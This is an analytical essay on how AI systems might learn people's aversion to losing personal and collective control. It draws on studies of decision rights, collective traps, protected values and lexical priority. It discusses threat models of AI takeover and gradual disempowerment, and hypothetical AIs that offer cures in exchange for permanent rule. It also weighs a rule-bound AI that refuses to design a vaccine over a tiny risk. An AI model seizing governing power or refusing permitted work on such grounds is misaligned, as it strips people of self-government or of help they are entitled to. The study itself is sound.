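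Whether help counts as a loss of power also depends on how power is measured. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. If a machine carried a care-home resident to every room on a fixed schedule, she would reach all of them, but her actions would make no difference to where she went. This measure would count that as a loss of power, while a measure of which rooms she could reach would not.

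They used it to study what happens to bystanders when an assistant tries to increase a single user's power. The simulations took place in grid worlds where the assistant could move boxes. Depending on the set-up, the bystander ended up with less power than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts. The bystanders followed fixed rules, whereas real people would adapt. Still, a personal AI that protected its owner's control could easily take control away from her neighbours, which is one reason to combine everyone's power, as Heitzig and Potham do.

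Designers who write human power into the objective also decide for everyone how much it is worth. More than a quarter of Freundt's online participants would have paid to avoid a choice, and an AI with that objective might give them more choices anyway. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to those that the evidence supports. But to use that evidence, the AI would again have to judge whether someone who refused its help was pursuing a goal or making a mistake.

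## Personal control and humanity's collective control

Most of the behavioural evidence so far concerns decisions that belong to one person, such as which gamble to take or how to word a message. People share control over decisions about courts, taxes and war, and an AI that took over a government would take that shared control from them. Even with an exact estimate of what each person would pay to pick her own gamble, a learner might still have little information about how much people would mind such a takeover.

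Personal control is a person's ability to make the decisions in her own life. Collective control is people's ability to decide together what their institutions do, and to change them.

People can have either personal or collective control without having much of the other. A woman might choose her own career, home, friends and religion in a country that an AI governs. The AI sets the taxes, appoints the judges and signs the treaties, and no vote or protest can remove it. She is content and has all the private choice she wants, but she and her fellow citizens have no collective control. In another country, most citizens might let AI assistants choose their meals, holidays and even careers. They have given up much of their personal control, but they still govern themselves because they elect a parliament that can switch off any AI system it dislikes.

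In practice, each kind of control partly depends on the other. The woman can choose her religion only until the AI legislates against it. If the citizens of the other country also let their assistants tell them how to vote, the assistants would in effect control parliament. But a learner can't treat the two as one quantity. Among millions of voters, a citizen who loses her vote loses almost no personal control, because one vote rarely decides an election, but if all the voters lose theirs, they lose control of the government.

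### How private choices can hide a shared objection

Suppose 100 people can each delegate some of their decisions to an AI. Anyone who delegates gains 3 units from better results and saved time. Each delegation also takes 0.05 units from every member of the group, including the person who delegates, because it leaves the group slightly less able to run its own affairs.

A member who delegates gains 3 − 0.05 = 2.95 compared with not delegating, whatever the others do. So everyone delegates, and each member ends up with 3 − 100 × 0.05 = −2, which is worse than if nobody had delegated.

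A learner that saw only these choices would infer that people prefer to delegate, which is true of each person given what the others do. But if it multiplied 2.95 by 100 to estimate the value of universal delegation to the group, it would get a gain of 295 units, when the group actually loses 200.

The same numbers fit the formula U = B − w·L. If each delegation removes 1% of the group's control, each member puts a weight of w = 5 on losing all of it. In one person's decision, B is 3 and L is 0.01, so U is 2.95. When everyone delegates, L is 1 and U is −2 for each person. She would still choose to delegate in private with any w below 300. In a town of 100,000 people, where each delegation removed a hundred-thousandth of the town's control, she would do so with any w below 300,000. The larger the group, the less we can learn from a private choice about how much people value collective control.

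We also can't tell this case from a harmless one by observing private choices. If each delegation took only 0.02 units from every member, each person would gain 2.98 by delegating, and everyone would end up 1 unit better off. No realistic amount of data on who delegates would let us tell a gain of 2.98 from one of 2.95.

A vote would easily distinguish the two cases. All 100 people would vote to ban delegation if the harm were 0.05, and against the ban if it were 0.02. In the first case, people would be voting to ban something they did every day. A learner with data on both their votes and their daily choices might classify one of these as a mistake, although both follow from the same preferences.

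### A measured trap

Economists have found a similar pattern in students' use of social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) defines a product market trap as a situation in which someone chooses to use a product when others use it, but would be better off if nobody did. The 100 people who delegate fit this definition.

In 2023 the researchers asked US college students who used TikTok or Instagram about three arrangements, each lasting four weeks:

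1. The student deactivates her own account while other students keep theirs.
2. She deactivates it after the researchers have asked all participating students at her university to do the same for money.
3. The researchers deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including hers.

The researchers found how much each student would need to be paid to accept each arrangement or, for the third, how much she would pay to bring it about. The students had the same incentive to answer truthfully as Bartling's participants.

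| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to stop alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others had also been asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to stop | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off without the platform | 60% | 46% |

A learner that offered students money to leave TikTok would conclude that four weeks of it was worth $55 to them. But the average user would have paid $24 to leave if everyone else left too. Being off TikTok while others use it is therefore $79 worse for a student than being on a campus where nobody uses it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, reports that the average amount students would pay for everyone to leave rose from $24 to $43 when non-users were included.

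A general dislike of technology companies probably doesn't explain these results, because students who answered the same questions about navigation apps wanted to keep those apps. However, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to share the account names they needed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the average user is probably less trapped than the average participant. The researchers also promised a mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram.

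These students feared missing out on other people's company, so their answers don't show that people who use AI feel trapped into giving up collective control. Researchers could use the same method to look for such a trap. They could ask residents of a town how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI advisers while everyone else kept using them, and how much they would pay for the whole town to stop. A large gap would reveal a downside that can't be seen from ordinary use. To find out whether that downside had anything to do with control, researchers could repeat the questions for an AI tool that has no bearing on who runs the town, such as a translation app.

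### Groups that hold a decision together

Experiments on decision rights have mostly tested people one at a time. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) repeated Bartling's delegation game with 60 principals who played alone and 60 who played in pairs. Each pair had to agree on every decision and could discuss it in an online chat for as long as they liked.

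People who played alone valued the gambles from delegating 17.0% more than the gambles from keeping control, almost exactly as in Bartling's original experiment. The average for pairs was 17.6%, but pairs differed greatly. Afterwards, the researchers asked each member whether she had felt excluded from the decisions or had given up at some point. In the 21 pairs where both members answered no to both questions, the value placed on keeping the decision averaged 8.6% and was indistinguishable from zero in four of the ten rounds. It averaged 38.7% in the other nine pairs.

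Buffat and colleagues regard this value as a distortion, because an organisation should care about the results of a decision and not about who makes it. In their interpretation, pairs that worked well together came closer to caring only about results. If whole societies behaved the same way, a harmonious one might hand power to a competent AI fairly readily, while a divided one would be determined to keep it.

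The evidence for this is thin. The striking figure comes from nine pairs, which the researchers classified using the pairs' own statements after playing. Disagreement within pairs could also have distorted the measurement. If one member's view prevailed when the pair set the agent's minimum effort, and the other's prevailed when the pair priced the gambles, the gap between the two answers could look like a love of control. Divided groups also don't always try to keep power. Half of the Europeans surveyed by IE University said they would give some parliamentary seats to an AI, and discontent with politicians may be one reason.

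### Personal control and support for outside authority

Some psychologists think that people who lack control over their own lives want somebody else to be in charge. According to compensatory control theory, people find randomness threatening, so when they feel they can't control events themselves, they take comfort in a powerful God or government that can.

*God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments in which lowering people's sense of personal control strengthened their belief in a controlling God and made them defend their social and political system more. Across 67 nations, lower personal control also went with greater support for government control.

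If the theory is right, an AI that took over people's daily decisions could weaken their wish to govern themselves collectively. They might feel less in control of their own lives and look for a strong authority, and the AI would be an obvious candidate. A system that learns people's preferences would then record growing support for AI government without detecting that the AI's actions had caused it.

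The experiments are not strong enough to make this a confident prediction. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Kay was one of the researchers on the replication. Participants recalled events from their lives meant to strengthen or weaken their sense of control, but this made no difference to their belief in a controlling God. The original experiment had about nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that a sample this small would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect of the size later research suggests.

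In the replication, Americans who generally felt less in control did believe more strongly in a controlling God, but there was no such relation among Dutch participants. The replication didn't test attitudes to government, which are more relevant to AI. The finding from 67 nations does concern government, but it is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since a government that controls a great deal leaves its citizens with less control.

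### Losing collective control without choosing to

People could also lose collective control without anyone, human or AI, setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions need people. A government depends on its citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the ministries, so it can't neglect them completely. If AI systems did this work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government could neglect its citizens. The paper compares such a government with those of oil-rich states, which can become less responsive to their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them.

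Each step in this direction might be attractive. A company that let AI make its investment decisions could outcompete one that required human approval, and an automated ministry could deliver better services for less money. People might grow richer and crime might fall. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law was. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system successfully pursued the goals it was given.

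This is in one respect a harder problem for preference learning than an AI seizing power, because nobody ever chooses between keeping collective control and losing it. Suppose each of the 100 people in the earlier example has an AI assistant that has perfectly learned her values, including the weight of 5 she puts on the group's control. Each assistant calculates that delegating is worth 3 − 0.05 to its user and recommends it, so the learned aversion to losing collective control doesn't change the outcome.

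An assistant that counted the effects on all 100 people would refuse to take over a decision, because each delegation gives the user 3 units but reduces the group's total by 5. But the refusal would leave its user 2.95 units worse off, and she could switch to an assistant that put her interests first. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to displace people who resist handing decisions to AI.

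They also warn that protecting one kind of influence may weaken another. A state could preserve people's spending power by taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this picture of a passive society implausible. He points out that the feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas people who disliked what was happening would organise, protest and change the rules. They might even do so early, because people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. For example, customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a similarly abrupt change in society, caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI.

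Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance is likely to work while governments and companies still need people's labour and cooperation, and much less likely afterwards. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect some resistance, but his historical comparisons, which he offers mainly as illustrations, can't show that it would come early enough.

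Strikes, protests and votes would give a learner valuable evidence, because people use them to pursue things they can't get by changing only their own behaviour. A learner trained on purchases and chatbot ratings would miss this evidence.

### Judgements about humanity as a whole

Some people may care about what happens to humanity over and above what happens to individuals. Research on human extinction offers a way to separate the two. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. They then asked larger samples to compare three outcomes, adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit:

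1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe kills 80% of people.
3. A catastrophe kills everyone.

Nearly everybody should agree that these three outcomes go from best to worst. The important question is which step is larger. Someone who cares mainly about the victims should choose the step from the first outcome to the second, because it involves more deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the step from the second to the third, because survivors of the second could rebuild.

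Among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the step to extinction was larger. These figures rose to 50% and 39% when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and to 77% and 67% when the researchers told them that survivors would eventually build a far better world. People therefore seem to care about humanity's future, but this concern may hardly show unless somebody draws attention to it.

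More recent surveys suggest that people also weigh this concern against others. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, between 7% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. As in the polls on off switches, people showed stronger support for a statement on its own than when they had to make trade-offs.

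Neither study included questions about AI replacing or ruling people, and someone can object to extinction without minding disempowerment. Most participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, whereas people might live comfortably under an AI government. Schubert and colleagues described a better world without war, crime or depression, but they didn't say who would run it. Some participants who thought losing that world would be so bad might have welcomed an AI that promised to build it.

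Researchers could adapt Parfit's comparison to ask about control. They could describe three equally prosperous worlds. In the first, people govern every country. In the second, AI systems permanently govern 80% of countries, and in the third, they permanently govern all of them. Someone who thinks the change from the second world to the third is worse than the change from the first to the second would show that she values at least some people being able to govern themselves, even if she isn't one of them.

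### Whose wishes count

Even if an AI learned exactly how each person felt about collective control, it would still have to combine their attitudes. More than a quarter of Freundt's online participants would pay to avoid a choice between gambles, and some people may likewise want to avoid choices about government. An AI can treat people differently in their private lives, but it can't permanently govern a country for the people who want it to while leaving everyone else there to govern themselves.

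Suppose that 27 of a town's 100 residents would each gain 12 units from permanently handing control of the town to an AI, and that the other 73 would each lose 4. The gains total 324 and the losses 292, so a learner that added them up would take control from 73 people who objected, to satisfy 27 who wanted to give it up. A majority vote would prevent this, but if the numbers were reversed, it would let 73 people give away the other 27's control. Requiring unanimous consent would protect everybody's control, but it would let one resident block an arrangement the other 99 wanted.

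There is a good argument for giving objections to AI rule more weight than wishes to defer to AI. In a self-governing town, a resident who doesn't want to make political decisions can abstain, follow a party or ask an AI how to vote. Under permanent AI rule, a resident who wants a say has no comparable way to get one. The town can therefore give people who want to defer much of what they want without taking anything from the rest.

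That argument doesn't cover everyone who would prefer an AI government. A member of a minority that the majority treats badly may want an AI to rule because it would be fairer. She has little control over her institutions now, and telling her that she may abstain doesn't answer her complaint. Her case shows that a person's wish for AI rule can have moral weight. It supports giving her better protection, which might include some role for AI, but it doesn't obviously entitle her to end self-government for everyone else.

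A designer could count people's power instead of weighing these wishes, as Heitzig and Potham propose. Collective control would be hard to detect this way, because they require the total to depend only on how much power each individual has.

Suppose a million other voters are each equally likely to want either of two policies. A citizen who can also vote gets the policy she wants about 50.04% of the time. If an AI instead ignores all the voters and picks at random, she gets it 50% of the time. Abolishing the vote would therefore reduce her power over this issue by only about 0.002 bits. Everyone else would lose the same amount, but the total would barely change because the formula doesn't add up a million small losses into a large one. If 90% of people wanted the same policy, they would lose far more by giving up the vote, but the measure is designed to leave out what people actually want.

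Voters who put an AI in charge permanently also decide for their children and for people not yet born. The data can't include choices, ratings or survey answers from those children and future people, so a learner that counted only recorded preferences would give them no weight.

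## Whether the aversion has absolute priority or a price

Suppose an AI offers the residents of a town benefits they badly want if they let it run the town. A large enough benefit will make up for losing their control if that control is tradeable, but no benefit will if control has lexical priority over other goods. The philosopher John Rawls took the word "lexical" from the way words are ordered in dictionaries, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

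Three residents might respond to the offer differently. Anna follows the formula U = B − w·L with w = 50, where B is the benefit and L is the share of the town's control that residents give up. She would give up a tenth of it for any benefit above 5, and all of it for any benefit above 50. Ben agrees with her about small losses but insists that residents keep at least half of their control, whatever the AI offers. Clara gives control lexical priority. She wouldn't give up 1% of it to save every life in the town, and she considers other benefits only when choosing between options that leave residents with equal control.

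No finite w can represent Clara, but a finite weight can act like an absolute rule if benefits have a ceiling. If no benefit from AI could exceed M, people with a w above M/L would refuse every offer that involved a loss of L. With M = 1,000 and L = 1, a weight of 1,200 is enough. People with that weight would still give up a tenth of their control for any benefit above 120. The ceiling also depends on what AI can do. If progress in AI raised M to 2,000, the same people would accept a loss of 1 for any benefit above 1,200. A learner trained only on their earlier refusals could wrongly infer an absolute rule, because refusing a benefit of B shows only that w is at least B/L.

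Benefits could also have a ceiling because each further benefit counts for less than the last. Smith illustrates this with headaches in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. If the first headache has a disvalue of 1, the second adds a half, the third adds a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2. A death with a disvalue of 2 is then worse than any number of headaches. Similarly, an AI that cured patients a million at a time might never produce benefits worth 2 units. But curing a patient in the second million would count for only half as much as curing one in the first, and Smith objects to valuing people's wellbeing so unequally.

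### When a tiny risk decides everything

Lexical priority causes more trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Economists and philosophers usually handle risk with expected utility theory, which ranks actions by the probability-weighted average value of their possible outcomes. The theory assumes the continuity axiom, which means that if outcome X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

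Let X be a world in which people keep control and an AI cures a terrible disease. In Y they keep control but the disease remains, and in Z they lose control for good and get no cure. Someone who values these at 100, 0 and −900 would find a gamble with a 90% chance of X and a 10% chance of Z exactly as good as Y, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. She would accept the gamble if the chance of Z were any smaller. Clara would refuse it however small the risk, even at one in a trillion. No gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y for her, so her preferences break the axiom.

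This doesn't show that Clara is irrational. Smith points out that many people think nobody should ever risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, and they would reject the axiom too. But most of us would drive to a pharmacy for a friend with a headache, despite some chance of killing a pedestrian on the way. If saving lives had lexical priority over relieving headaches, and any risk of death counted, we would have to refuse to make the trip.

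If we represented Clara by giving the loss of control an infinitely negative value, a plan with a 20% chance of ending human control would be exactly as bad as one with a one-in-a-billion chance, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medicines, each of which could kill the patient. If death had infinitely negative value, the theory would permit her to give the most dangerous one.

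Smith avoids this result by giving each outcome two values instead of one. Applied to control, the theory would compare plans first by their expected loss of control, and by their other benefits only if the plans tie. This ranks the safest plan first, as it should, but two plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the other benefits would hardly ever count. An AI that followed this rule would refuse to design a vaccine if doing so raised the chance of people losing control from one in a billion to two in a billion.

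Uncertainty about people's values has the same effect. Suppose a learner assigned a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that people give control lexical priority. If the learner averaged over its hypotheses, an infinite penalty under that hypothesis would decide every choice that involved control.

### Cut-offs and their costs

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of applying lexical priority to risky choices has a serious problem. If a rule with lexical priority applies to any risk at all, it forbids almost everything. If it applies only when the outcome is certain, it rarely forbids anything, because people are hardly ever certain what an action will do. A defender of lexical priority might therefore choose a cut-off, such as applying the rule to any risk above 1% and weighing smaller risks against benefits in the ordinary way.

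Small risks add up, which is a problem for a cut-off. Suppose a town can hand 100 services to separate AI systems, and each handover has an independent 0.9% chance of permanently taking control away from residents. Each handover is below the 1% cut-off, but two together carry a risk of about 1.8%, and all 100 carry a risk of about 60%. The rule therefore permits each handover judged separately, even if the town makes all the others, but forbids the 100 handovers judged together.

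The town could apply the cut-off to the whole series of handovers instead. Huemer rejects this approach because it would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. Even courts that convicted people only when extremely confident of guilt would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials. It would also be unclear whose actions belonged to the series. For example, a hospital might have to turn down a harmless scheduling system because a bank had used up the permitted risk the day before.

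A limit on the risk to each person or town doesn't work either. A limit of 10% on any one town's risk of permanent AI rule would forbid a plan with a 10.1% chance of putting a single town under such rule, but would permit an AI to choose one of ten towns at random and take it over permanently. Huemer makes the same point with a soldier who, under a similar limit, may not shoot one man with a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but may destroy one of ten cities at random.

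Smith considers ignoring very unlikely outcomes. In his example, someone can relieve a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of ten million, one of which is poisoned. If she ignores any outcome less likely than one in five million, the rule permits her to hand one over. But the answer depends on how she divides up the outcomes. If she treats each pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, so she has to ignore them all and has no basis for a decision. Smith recognises that cut-offs make the theory unstable, and proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal instead of improbable. That may work for familiar risks such as car journeys, but nobody has enough experience of advanced AI to know which outcomes would be abnormal.

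Ben's threshold limits how much control people lose, not the risk of losing it. It lets him accept ordinary conveniences without agreeing to complete AI rule, but it also leads to odd choices. He might let residents' control fall from 60% to 50% for a benefit of 5, then refuse to let it fall to 49.9% for a cure for cancer. Near the threshold, he also has Clara's problem with tiny risks.

Huemer's own solution is to replace lexical priority with finite weights. If losing control for certain has weight W, a probability p of losing it has weight p × W. With W at 1,000,000, people would refuse almost any offer that was certain to take away their control, but would accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing it for any benefit above 1. This is much easier to build into a learner than the alternatives. It also leaves people exposed to what Thorstad calls rapid swamping, because an AI that could produce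 a benefit of 2,000,000 would have a reason to take control.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Psychologists call a value protected when people say that no benefit could justify sacrificing it. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) propose that these values express absolute rules about actions, not judgements about their consequences. For example, people with a protected value for forests say that one shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase wouldn't affect any forest.

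A protected value for human control might therefore be a rule that an AI must not take control from people. Someone who held this value would object to an AI seizing power even to stop a worse AI from doing so. The formula U = B − w·L would not capture this objection however large w was, because it counts only how much control people end up with. If the worse AI would have taken all control and the better one took half, the better one's takeover would score higher.

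*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important. Putting a price on one is a taboo trade-off. In the researchers' experiments, people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm the threatened value. The researchers expected most Americans, liberal or conservative, to believe that nobody should buy or sell the basic rights of democratic citizenship.

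This makes it hard to ask people what they would want in return for giving up self-government. Tetlock and colleagues argue that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted, so a refusal to name a price may be a way of showing loyalty. They also note that people may not act as if a value has infinite weight, even when their community claims it does. A man might be insulted by an offer of $10,000 for his vote but stay at home on election day because it is raining. A learner would infer an infinite w from his answer and a tiny one from his behaviour, although he may sincerely think both that votes aren't for sale and that his own won't change the result.

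In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how well such absolute judgments hold up under questioning. In one experiment, an interviewer asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable. They could think of some about half the time, but they changed only about 10% of their absolute answers.

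A later experiment with 44 people gave similar results. When people thought of a counterexample to an absolute answer, they gave up that answer 40% of the time, compared with 5% when they couldn't think of one. But they found counterexamples to only about a third of the answers the researchers challenged, and some people became more absolute about other actions. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, a drop that could easily have been due to chance.

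People dropped their objections much more often when the harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. It divides the cases into two groups. In the first, people said that no risk of the harm was acceptable, or that the wheat would be unacceptable even without the harm. In the second, they said neither.

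| Chance of harm | Approval with a protected value | Approval without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If the people in the middle column had meant what they said, every figure there would be zero. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They also mention another explanation: people may treat a chance of one in ten million as no chance at all. These people would be using something like Smith's cut-off, and might still refuse any benefit in return for a harm that was certain. The results are therefore good evidence that people will accept small risks to things they call priceless, but weaker evidence that they would trade those things away.

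Protected values may also be more stable than "weakly held" suggests. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports a study that described the same outcomes of environmental choices either positively or negatively. The wording strongly affected people with few protected values but made no difference to people with strong ones. If this also holds for control over AI, people with the most absolute views might give the most consistent answers to a system learning their preferences.

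People who give control infinite weight could also dominate the result. Baron and Leshner point out that if a few people give a forest infinite value, the average value is infinite whatever everybody else thinks. A learner that averaged people's weights on control would have the same problem with even one person like Clara. It could use the median instead, but then it would treat her as if she had given control a large but finite weight.

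None of these studies concerned AI, and most participants in Baron and Leshner's experiments were students. The results suggest that a learner shouldn't take "never" literally when people are talking about small risks, but they give little reason to think that people who say "never" about permanent AI rule would change their minds if offered enough.

### What surveys about AI have not asked

No survey or choice experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people how much control over AI they would give up for a named benefit, such as a cure or a higher income. The closest questions omit either control over AI or the benefit offered for giving it up.

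The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey came close to asking about an absolute rule. It found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. But people can want AI to exist and still refuse to let it govern them. In 2026, Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* reported that 43% of respondents chose a statement about AI's potential to improve life, while 49% chose one about the risks of job losses, loss of privacy and abuse of data.

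*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used a better method for measuring trade-offs, a conjoint experiment, in seven countries. People evaluated packages that differed in several features at once, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The features included whether regulation should put innovation or safety first, and whether governments or companies should oversee AI. Safety covers many things besides human control, but researchers could easily add a feature such as whether voters can remove an AI from office. If people were evenly split between a removable AI and a permanent one that raised their income by $20,000 a year, that sum would be a rough price for the right to remove it.

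*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth after an AI takeover. It concludes that reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth spending resources on even if the risk is low. But the model describes what a planner should do, so it isn't evidence of what people would accept. It also focuses on outcomes such as human extinction or a drastically worse future, which people would want to avoid even if they didn't mind being ruled by an AI.

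### Extrapolating from the laboratory

Without direct evidence, a learner might use the prices that people put on making their own decisions in laboratory experiments. The average premium was 5.0% in Freundt and colleagues' experiment with gambles and 16.7% in Bartling's delegation game. If people valued control over their institutions in the same way, they would on average give it up for a benefit about 5% to 17% larger than they would get by keeping it. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes 17% larger in about eight years, so people would be giving up self-government for a gain they could soon have without doing so.

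This estimate is far too uncertain for an AI to act on. Even in the laboratory, people's prices differed widely. Among Bartling and colleagues' principals, the standard deviation was 15.6 percentage points, so someone one standard deviation above the average would have wanted a premium of about 32%. The evidence that the premium grows in proportion to the stakes comes from doubling them only once, and going from one franc to a trillion would take about 40 doublings.

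Bartling and colleagues mention one case with much higher stakes. In 1998, Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham called off what would have been the largest merger in history because their top executives couldn't agree on who would make which decisions. The companies merged two years later, after one of the chief executives had retired. This is only an anecdote, and the executives were also negotiating over their own careers, but it suggests that people sometimes still care about control when large sums are involved.

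The price of control could also rise steeply as people lose more of it. Suppose one woman's loss is proportional to the share of control she gives up, so that losing 1% costs her 1 unit and losing everything costs her 100. Another woman values control at

V = 100·ln(c)

where c is the share she still has and ln is the natural logarithm. Losing the first 1% costs her 1.005 units, so an experiment with small decisions could hardly tell the two women apart. But going from 2% to 1% costs the second woman 69 units, and no benefit could make up for losing the last of her control. She has a price for every partial loss and none for a complete one. A learner that had seen only small losses would have no way of knowing which woman it was dealing with.

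A permanent loss of control may also be worse than many temporary ones. People who gave up their government for good would lose their main way of correcting mistakes, and could not reverse the decision if their values changed. Private choices may not show how much people would sacrifice to preserve collective control, so their aversion to a shared loss may be stronger than any of those choices reveal.

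People might instead give much the same answer whether they stand to lose a little control or a lot. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) warns that people often judge how important a good is without considering how much of it is at stake. Suppose residents say they would each pay $100 a year to stop an AI from running the library, which accounts for 1% of their control over the town, and the same amount to stop it from running the whole town. The first answer implies that w is $10,000 and the second that it is $100. A learner that used the library answer to predict the town answer would predict $10,000, which is 100 times what residents said they would pay.

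Asking about large and small harms together may reduce this problem. People with protected values often say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. But when Baron and Leshner showed 52 people a table of harms ranging from one instance to 125, those with protected values were less willing to accept the larger harms. The computer did not let anyone rate a worse case as more acceptable, which may have drawn attention to the amounts. Showing people the library and the whole town side by side might likewise lead them to give different prices. It would still be hard to tell whether those prices reflected how much each loss mattered to them or just a sense that the larger loss should get a larger number.

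### The experience machine and a cure for all disease

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a thought experiment about whether people want anything besides good experiences. The machine gives a person floating in a tank whatever experiences she has chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and she believes they are real. Nozick thought we would refuse to use it because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

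If Nozick is right that people care about more than how their lives feel, control could matter to them even when losing it would leave them just as happy. But someone may refuse his experience machine for reasons other than wanting control. She may want to know the truth, care about people outside the machine or worry that it will break. An AI government could leave her with true beliefs and a real family, so she might reject the machine and still accept the government.

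She may also prefer the life she already has. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. He asked people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about their real life, they split fairly evenly between leaving and staying. When he told them that in reality they were in prison, most chose to stay. If people cared about reality above everything else, nearly all would have chosen to leave in both cases. Their answers suggest that some of the usual reluctance to enter the machine comes from attachment to the status quo.

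A similar test for control might begin with an AI that can cure all disease if people let it govern them permanently. Clara would refuse even though disease kills tens of millions of people a year, while Anna would accept if the cure was worth more than 50 units to her. But many people would question the offer, because a benevolent AI would surely share the cure without demanding power first. In Baron and Leshner's experiments, people faced with a conflict between two protected values said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided. The scenario would therefore have to explain why the cure depended on AI rule. For example, the cure might work only if the AI could permanently overrule governments on food, travel and medicine.

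One could reverse the scenario by asking people to imagine that an AI has governed for a century and there is no disease. They can take back control, but disease will return if they do. Someone who would refuse the original offer and also refuse to end the AI's rule may be attached to the status quo. Let s be the value she places on avoiding a change. She refuses AI rule when w·L + s is greater than B, and refuses to end it when B + s is greater than w·L. Both hold only if B and w·L differ by less than s. If the cure is worth 100 to her and s is 20, her two refusals together show that she values control at between 80 and 120, while either refusal alone would give only one of those bounds.

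Her answers might also reflect a principle. Baron and Leshner report that some people would refuse to destroy a forest for economic gain but would destroy it to prevent an economic loss. She may likewise think it wrong to give up self-government for a cure, and wrong to bring back disease to regain self-government. Researchers could check by asking her which of two existing countries an orphaned child should live in, one with disease and self-government or one with neither. The child has no status quo to keep, and neither choice would change how anyone is governed or bring disease back.

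## Adaptation and habituation to lost control

People who had lived under an AI government for a century might be content with it. How much their contentment counts in the government's favour depends on how they became content.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster takes up the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit his options. He didn't set out to change his mind, and he probably doesn't know he did. Elster contrasts this with learning, which a change of circumstances doesn't undo. A fox who has tasted the grapes and found them sour will leave them alone even if he can later reach them, but the fox in the fable will probably want them again.

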